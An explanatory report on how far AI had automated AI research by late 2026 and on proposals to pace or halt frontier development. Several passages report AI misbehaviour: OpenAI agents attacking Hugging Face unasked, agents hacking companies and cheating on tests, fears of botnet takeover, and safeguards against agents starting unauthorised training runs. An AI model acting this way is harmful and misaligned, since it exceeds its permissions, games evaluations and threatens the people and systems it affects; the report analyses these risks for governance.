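By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be slightly too low, because Anthropic can't trace every line, and some of the remaining lines came from automatic generators rather than people.

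In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality. Engineers also use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. For example, in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same, but Anthropic had long been putting off this kind of cleanup, so the fixes didn't save four years of anybody's work.

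Anthropic also asked its researchers in March 2026 how much AI helped them. The median answer among 130 employees was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic suspects the true gain was somewhat smaller, since METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. By November, staff were informally reporting a twelvefold boost, which may also be too high for the same reason.

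On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. A task counted as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Another Claude model judged this, and the mix of tasks changed over time, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

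### Running experiments that people have specified

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible. The model repeatedly rewrites and times the code, and the result has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speed-up.

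Anthropic points out that the 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so it doesn't mean that the company can train its models 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more useful, because they all did the same task. But the task suits AI unusually well, because the goal of speed was set in advance and can be measured with a timer.

Anthropic also gave agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Expected scores ranged from what the weak supervisor could achieve alone to what the strong model achieved when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between those scores in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined working time and roughly $18,000 of compute.

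The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. If the two researchers each worked 40 hours, the agents worked ten times as long as both of them together. The agents cost only about $22 an hour, so the project is better evidence that companies can buy a lot of competent experimentation than that agents are four times as good at it as people.

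### Choosing what to try next

Research judgement is harder to test because there is no answer key. Anthropic built a test from its own researchers' Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026, picking 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had chosen the better step.

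In moments when the researcher had chosen a poor next step, the judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions about 20% of the time.

Suppose every research decision belonged to one of these two groups, and a company let the model make all of them. If *p* is the share of decisions that researchers get wrong, the model would make the better choice in 0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) of cases. This is more than half only if researchers get more than 68% of decisions wrong. The model's suggestions could still be useful even if *p* were well below 68%, provided researchers recognised the better ones.

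*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives a more impressive result from a tougher comparison, against outside experts doing their best. To separate research taste from coding skill, the test allowed the model or expert only to describe experiments and interpret the results. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, ran the experiments on a single H100. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time over at most 120 hours.

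The eight tasks covered work such as selecting pretraining data, training language models and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt became the baseline for that task.

The main score is the chip time the best expert needs to reach a given result, divided by the chip time the model needs. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The best models' scores had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

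The size of the lead is uncertain because there were only eight tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 refused one task and scored 1.68 on the other seven, with an interval from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may not have beaten the experts. Opus 5.5 also refused one task.

The quality of models' final results, measured against the experts' results, improved much more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months throughout the period. Models have therefore become much quicker at reaching a good result, but their ability to find a better one has improved far more slowly. Reaching good results quickly would be especially valuable to a hidden project with few chips. But the score measures time on the same hardware, so a score of 2.3 doesn't make 16 chips equivalent to 37.

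TasteVal also leaves out a large part of research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn's definition of taste includes choosing a problem, but they give every participant the problem and a quick, reliable way to check progress.

Models do worse when they have to judge ideas without testing them. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and tests whether a model prefers the same proposal in each pair as experienced researchers do. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, while Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing.

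*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and had them propose what research to do next. It compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models fell well short of the researchers, both in the literature they cited and in their ideas.

These two tests reward agreement with people, so a model with unusual but better ideas could score badly. METR's evidence is harder to explain that way. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, reports METR's latest tests, including some that depend on judgement. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).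 The staff need such evaluations for their own work, so they were in a good position to judge.

Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also concludes that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D, based on Epoch AI's early results from a new test called InnovationEval.

### Whole research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has estimated how often agents finish the tasks that its own researchers give them. Its November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), sorts those tasks by how long a person would take. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

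| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, which could bias the trend. The figures understate the improvement if researchers gave agents harder work as the agents improved, and overstate it if researchers learned which tasks agents handle well and stopped assigning the others.

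Success also depended greatly on the type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks writing code to run models and serve them to users. Monitoring probably suits agents because a training run produces a steady stream of measurements and many faults are familiar. Serving code has to work quickly and reliably across many chips, and a mistake may appear only under heavy use.

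People were still needed for some difficult engineering as well as for choosing problems. A company that lost its specialist engineers might have struggled as much as one that lost its best researchers. If agents got much better at writing the code that runs AI models, the same chips could support more automated researchers.

An agent that completes 46% of short tasks would complete a much smaller share of whole projects. If a project consists of five tasks in a row and the agent has a 46% chance of completing each one, it would finish all five without help about 2% of the time. At 79% per task, it would finish all five 31% of the time. These figures are rough, because an agent can retry a failed task and one failure makes another more likely. But they show why people who spend little time on each task can still be essential to the project.

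OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that a person had stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the previous six months. The company also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using categories from Epoch AI. Output of every type had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total.

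The median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at OpenAI's public prices, rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 by October, when researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day. Emberson found the same pace of growth in a separate analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Some of the increase may come from researchers switching to more expensive models, so agents did not necessarily do four times as much work.

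OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. If 40% was the most they would give up, 60 people with agents were worth about as much to them as 100 people without, which implies a boost of about 1.7 times. That is far below the fourfold boost that Anthropic's staff estimated in March. Researchers may dislike losing colleagues, and a smaller team might lack important skills. Still, the gap is a good reason not to rely on any single survey.

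### What the companies declare

OpenAI announced on September 6 that, by its own measurements, it had met the goal it set a year earlier of building an automated research intern. Its definition of an intern includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet by October its agents were completing only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without intervention. A system can still qualify if people often have to correct it, because an intern works under human direction. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

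In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. On November 6, Cotra argued that, judging by METR's report, Anthropic had apparently already met it. Four days later, Anthropic declared in its amended filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not its observations of current models.

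A company that declares a threshold met because it expects to reach it can prepare before the change arrives. But outsiders can't check an internal forecast the way they can check an observed pace, by comparing it with the company's past models. The declaration also doesn't settle whether AI had already doubled the pace, which is where Cotra and Anthropic appear to differ.

### Which thresholds AI had reached

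The last column below gives a judgement, except where it reports a company's own declaration.

| Threshold | Most relevant evidence | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of a company's code | More than 80% of merged lines at Anthropic in May | Passed |
| OpenAI's research intern | OpenAI's measurements in September | Passed, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI's High threshold, equal to giving every researcher a capable engineering assistant | The median OpenAI researcher used agents daily and delegated tasks lasting hours | Probably passed |
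| Anthropic's doubled pace | METR's estimate and Anthropic's filing | Met on expectation, according to Anthropic; met or near on observation |
| An automated coder that could replace a whole coding staff | Claude's code was about as good as people's at Anthropic, but agents completed only 25% of serving-code tasks at OpenAI | Near for routine code, unmet overall |
| A METR time horizon of two months | At least 16 hours for Mythos Preview in spring | Probably unmet |
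| OpenAI's fivefold speed-up | METR would not have been surprised by a pace of about three times at Anthropic | Unmet |
| Anthropic's replacement of all its research staff, or Google's automation level | People still set priorities and often corrected agents | Unmet |
| A model that builds its successor with no human work | The same | Unmet |

If the recent trend continues, models would reach the two-month horizon in autumn 2027. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, which is 4.5 doublings from 16 hours, and Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. The date could be earlier because METR could establish only that Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours.

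If all the researchers had left in December, further progress would have depended heavily on the instructions they left behind. TasteVal suggests that agents could keep making good use of chips if they had a list of well-defined problems and a reliable way to score the results. A company that expected a walkout, or a government planning a secret project, could prepare such a list in advance. Progress might then continue for months, though probably not in directions the researchers hadn't thought of before they left. So the unmet thresholds near the bottom of the table are somewhat less reassuring than they look.

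### When full automation might come

Anthropic argues that progress would accelerate even if models never learned to choose problems well, because most advances in AI come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while breakthroughs such as the transformer are years apart. People would spend their time setting directions, and each would steer far more work than before.

That argument is fairly convincing about speed, but in that future a halt could still work through the people who chose the problems.

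Anthropic gives no date for full automation. In June 2026 it expected that by some point in 2027 AI systems would manage tasks that take a person weeks, if the trend in METR's time horizon continued. OpenAI has set March 2028 as a target, rather than a forecast, for an automated AI researcher. By its own measure, it met its first target on schedule, which makes the second more credible. But OpenAI describes a researcher that works under human supervision, so even if OpenAI meets the second target, people might still be able to stop the work by quitting.

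The most alarming dates come from extrapolating METR's finding about Anthropic. On November 6, Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds. Three days later, Mowshowitz used similar reasoning to suggest that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away. He also calls the extrapolation naive and lists several ways it could fail, including bottlenecks and mistaken estimates. The extrapolation assumes that AI was the main cause of the faster pace and that each speed-up will produce another. Both assumptions are disputed, and the extrapolation rests largely on one company's record.

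Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model that uses an estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. Replacing that estimate with TasteVal's three-month doubling time moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. It also raised the chance that better taste alone could sustain accelerating progress from 51% to 88%. But researchers have only just begun to measure research taste, and the three-month figure comes from a trend less than a year old, on tasks with quick feedback. The forecast would presumably have moved much less if they had used the slower trend in final scores.

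### What researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies, nine were at universities, and the rest were at other companies or non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

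Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI would first speed up programming, then take over parts of research while people set the direction, and eventually run complete research cycles. One professor expected that by then people would be slowing the work down and that "the companies will try to remove the humans". The evidence from 2026 fits the middle of that path fairly well. One frontier researcher had imagined a coding assistant that made them five times as fast, and within about six months Anthropic's staff were estimating a fourfold gain in output.

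The interviewees disagreed about when AI would reach the last stage, and university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier companies. Two participants disliked the term "intelligence explosion". Field and colleagues also cite published critics, including François Chollet, who argue that diminishing returns or basic constraints would prevent runaway self-improvement.

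Participants also disagreed about secrecy. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep research-capable models for internal use, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the circumstances. One start-up founder thought others overestimated the chance of secrecy, because companies have to raise billions of dollars a year and need revenue to show investors.

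The sample can't show how common any of these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. They found ten of the 25 through referrals and professional contacts, some from a training programme for AI safety researchers, and chose seven others because they had written about related subjects. People who dismiss the idea of automated AI research had little reason to spend an hour discussing it. The split between company and university researchers is also hard to interpret. Company researchers see unreleased models and internal results, so they may know more, but they have also chosen to work at companies betting on automated research.

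## Proposals to hold development short of the marker

If full automation would make a halt much harder, governments have to act before it arrives, and some forecasters think that leaves them about a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project all predict that AI will be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Before METR's November report, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

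Pacing, which means limiting the speed of frontier development without stopping it, would postpone that date. But a government that did nothing with an extra year would face the same problem a year later, with more chips in the world. A proposal's value therefore depends on both how much time it gains and whether it leaves anybody better able to stop development.

### A rule that people must approve

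In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on several red lines for AI. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says that AI systems shouldn't "be able to" copy or improve themselves without explicit human "approval and assistance". The rule also covers an AI system that creates a new system as capable as itself. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Yao, one of China's top computer scientists.

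For a halt, the word "assistance" matters more than "approval". If the rule required only approval, a manager could sign every proposal from an AI system without reading it, and the research would continue even if every researcher left. If AI also needs people's help to finish the work, those people can still stop it by leaving.

The words "be able to" are harder to apply. Suppose a company has a model that could build its own successor but doesn't let it. On a strict reading, the company has already passed the marker. A looser reading would let the company comply by using access controls, which it could remove in an afternoon.

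In IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, the scientists suggested a way to enforce the rule. Developers would have to demonstrate to their own governments that their systems won't cross the red lines, and countries could require compliance for access to their markets. But there is no accepted test for such systems, so it's unclear what a developer would demonstrate.

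In April 2025 a group of researchers led by Joshua Clymer tried to work out what the red line should mean in practice once AI agents do much of the research. They proposed four minimum safeguards:

1. Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even after automating that work.
2. They should be able to detect internal agents that seriously misuse compute, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.
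3. They should quickly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from automated research.
4. They should secure their software against theft by the time rapid autonomous improvement becomes possible.

A company could adopt all four safeguards and still automate its research as fast as before. But they would make a later halt easier, because the government would have some warning, the staff would still know what they were stopping, and fewer stolen copies would be running elsewhere.

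### What the July letter asks for

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a three-paragraph letter published in July 2026, employees of frontier laboratories ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They say that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone down together don't exist. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reprints the letter in full.

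The signatories don't ask anyone to slow down now, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they call for neither a stop nor a pause. They don't specify what level of automation should trigger a stop or pause either. That vagueness helped attract signatures, because people who disagree about whether a slowdown is necessary can agree that it should be possible.

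By one count on the day of publication, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. But the signatories were unusually senior, and included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026).

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time, but thought the letter played down the danger. He objected in particular to its mention of security measures and oversight, which he doesn't expect to contain an AI system that is rapidly improving itself.

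Soares may be right about that, but the request is still the right one. Barnett argues that slowing and stopping need largely the same mechanisms. Governments would be better able to halt development if they built the tools the letter describes than if every company worked a little more slowly.

### Moving chips away from research

The week after the letter appeared, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested four ways for the US government to do it:

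| Option | Example of the rule | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to serve customers | They could generate training data in advance, and people could still find ways to run models more cheaply |
| Minimum allocations | At least 70% of compute serves customers and 25% goes to safety research | A customer could generate training data and pass it back to the company |
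| Lag | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk limit | Outside assessors keep each company's existential risk below 1% a month | Companies would press the assessors to find low risks |

Under the second option, companies would have to publish nearly all of the code and results from their safety research. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety research would then pay for the chips and share the benefits with its rivals.

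The example risk limit is very permissive. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, their combined risk over 18 months would be about 42%. The AI Futures Project calls such a threshold enormously high, but guesses that development at full speed would carry a 75% risk of AI takeover.

By November the group preferred to limit compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their chips, that an independent auditor check the disclosures, and that companies then shift chips from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. They estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

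In their illustration, a company starts with 64% of its compute on capabilities research. Reducing that to 15% is a 4.3-fold cut, which by the earlier formula for automated research would slow the work about threefold. But because the cap is a share of the company's compute, it allows more chips for capabilities research as the company's total grows. If that total doubled every seven months, capabilities researchers would have as many chips as before the cut after about 15 months, unless regulators kept lowering the cap.

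The disclosures could remain in use after the delay ends. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any limit on research short of switching off the chips depends on them, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody was checking. A rule about which models may do research would depend on them too. A government with verified disclosures from every large data centre would have solved a substantial part of the problem of enforcing a halt at home.

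The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has a narrower plan to limit specified kinds of automated research and redirect the resources. That might burden companies less than a cap on all capabilities research, but auditors would have to recognise the restricted work, which can look much like ordinary programming.

None of these domestic rules binds China. The AI Futures Project's more ambitious proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would slow development through an international deal. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate either Plan A or the draft agreement from Scher and colleagues. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

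Of these plans, an international deal would do the most to keep a halt possible, because inspectors would already be checking both countries' chips when somebody wanted to stop. It also depends on more things going right than the other plans do, including Chinese consent and verification equipment that engineers haven't finished.

### Amodei's speed limit

In September 2026, Amodei, who runs one of the companies these rules would restrain, gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

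He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, so he believes "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. He adds that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

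He turned this into an outline for a law in his November essay. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, submit to outside testing, and allow embedded evaluators. They couldn't train or deploy models above certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. The government could also block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, even if the company meant to use it only internally.

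The most novel part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company couldn't use it to improve future frontier models. A qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei calls this "a control rod", after the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that the company may use a new model for safety and security work during those two weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 and 60 days to pressure from investors and the AI race.

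Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and the company would extend it if safety and security hadn't improved enough. The company used the time to strengthen its defences, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

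The wait would only delay the point at which people are no longer needed for AI research, because a model could take over all of the research on day 61. The agency's power to extend the wait and the government's power to block a training run seem more useful for a halt. An agency that could extend the wait indefinitely could keep every new model out of AI research, if it could tell which models the companies were running.

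### How much time a wait would gain

Suppose a company normally produces a new generation of models every *c* days, but has to wait *w* days before using each one for research. If all capabilities research stopped during the wait, the cycle would lengthen to *c* + *w* days.

But the company can continue its research with the previous model during the wait. If the new model would make research *k* times as fast, the company can use the previous model to do *w*/*k* days' worth of the new model's work in a wait of *w* days. Each generation then arrives only *w*(1 − 1/*k*) days late. If *k* is 1.5, the delay is a third of the wait.

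The table uses that value. The figures in brackets show what would happen if all capabilities research stopped.

| Days between generations without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 185 (194) | 200 (240) | 210 (270) |
| 90 | 95 (104) | 110 (150) | 120 (180) |
| 30 | 35 (44) | 49 (90) | 56 (120) |

(In the bottom row, the company finishes each successor before the 60-day or 90-day wait is over. An even older model has to do part of the work, so the simple formula no longer applies exactly.)

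A 14-day wait would barely affect a company that produced a new generation every six months. The longer waits would have much more effect if automation shortened the cycle to a month. An attractive feature of the proposal is that it would slow progress most when progress was fastest. People who doubt that AI will ever speed up its own development should also find it easy to accept, since they would expect it to cause little delay.

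A 14-day wait would gain 28 days over six generations at least 90 days apart, and a 60-day wait would gain 120. More detailed modelling gives similar results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by about two months. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they aren't independent, and their close match with the table's assumptions is partly luck.

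Amodei's proposed wait would therefore fall well short of the extra year or two he wants, at least until an agency extended it. The AI Futures Project's nine-month lag would come closer. Under the same assumptions, it would lengthen a 90-day cycle to about 169 days and add more than 15 months over six generations. The public would also usually get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it, so outsiders would know more about what the automated researchers could do.

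Companies could weaken any such rule by improving their models in many small steps, none of which counted as "significantly" more capable. Lifland's estimates generously assume that the wait applies to every improvement. A company could also use the older model to queue up experiments for the new one to start when the wait ended.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) prefer combining a deployment lag with a compute cap, if politically feasible. The cap slows research immediately, and the lag has more effect later.

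Amodei calls the six-week delay in pretraining "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both could be right, because Anthropic gives up several weeks to its competitors, but its research and theirs continue during the delay.

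### Whether to slow down or stop

Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that powerful AI could not be built safely.

These are mainly reasons a halt would be undesirable. Only the rivalry with authoritarian states makes a halt look infeasible, and that obstacle is political. A company can stop by itself, as Amodei's promise implies, and the states that host nearly all the chips could switch them off if they agreed to.

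Rivalry with China is still a serious objection to slowing down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, not a research lead of a few months. As AI does more of the research, research capacity depends increasingly on compute, so the United States could slow down and keep its ability to catch up. That argument depends on export controls continuing to work. The AI Futures Project adds that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because the American models and methods available for Chinese companies to copy would be less advanced.

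Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, and so would probably require a deal with China.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, wants the companies to stop now. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He had understood Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow down to 50. The 14-day wait led him to revise that figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He calculates that if six more generations would take AI beyond Anthropic's control, the waits would gain 84 days.

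Even that is generous to Anthropic, because it assumes that nothing happens during the waits. So Häggström is right that a 14-day wait is inadequate for gaining time. Lifland sees some value in it as practice for a longer one, which seems fair.

Häggström also argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. But a company that stops alone delays only itself. If its rivals are three months behind, they reach the same point three months later, perhaps with less caution. Supporters of a unilateral stop hope that the company's sacrifice would persuade governments and other companies to follow. It might, but no leading company has tried stopping alone.

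Others share his conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better, and warns that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doesn't trust the companies to restrain themselves at all, and notes that Amodei's concerns weren't strong enough to make him delay Anthropic's IPO.

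Others would let automation go further and use the automated researchers for safety work first. Carlsmith, who weighs this case, distinguishes "safety progress", learning to develop more capable systems safely, from "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Automated researchers could speed up safety progress enormously. A halt before they existed would leave the hardest safety problems to people alone, and might therefore have to last much longer.

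A model good enough to do original safety research can probably do capabilities research too. By the time the plan could begin, governments would already have to control inference as well as training, and someone could steal the model's weights. People would also have to check safety research from systems whose honesty was in doubt. The agents in Anthropic's supervision experiment did well, but on a problem that people already knew how to score.

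The plan is more convincing if governments prepare the controls beforehand. If auditors were already checking how companies used their chips, a company could assign its best models to safety research for a year without secretly advancing. Without such checks, a company that promised to work on safety first would be hard to distinguish from one that was still racing.

### Whether approaching the marker makes a halt more likely

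Governments may become more willing to stop as automation advances, although the argument so far has treated their willingness as fixed. After the July letter, Kokotajlo became noticeably more optimistic that people would choose to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that he had discussed the need to slow AI development. In September, the legislators behind three state AI laws called that summer's incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

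The public seems receptive to such proposals. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. On November 30, the day Anthropic announced its 14-day wait, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

None of this shows support for a halt. People who think AI is moving too fast may still object to losing the services they use. Burnham's principle resembles the 2024 red line, and a government could endorse the principle while its companies automated nearly everything under human supervision. According to Parekh, the heads of several rival companies agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours, but Nvidia's chief executive dissented and Washington called it a hoax. The White House has since arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents,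 which Amodei welcomed.

Public alarm may also depend more on visible incidents than on automation itself. Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face as much weight as faster progress, and the state legislators wrote about agents that hacked companies and cheated on tests. If a company automated the rest of its research without such an incident, few people might be alarmed. Companies would meanwhile have more reason to continue, because the first to automate its research could expect a large advantage.

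In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) opposes a pause, arguing that it would be a blunder to stop and later resume from a worse position. Leicht still expects governments to try to control the pace of AI development soon, once progress is fast enough to frighten people, and warns that they will adopt a flawed mechanism if nobody has developed a better one. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already impose a crude mechanism with almost no preparation, by ordering US AI companies to use all their chips to serve customers.
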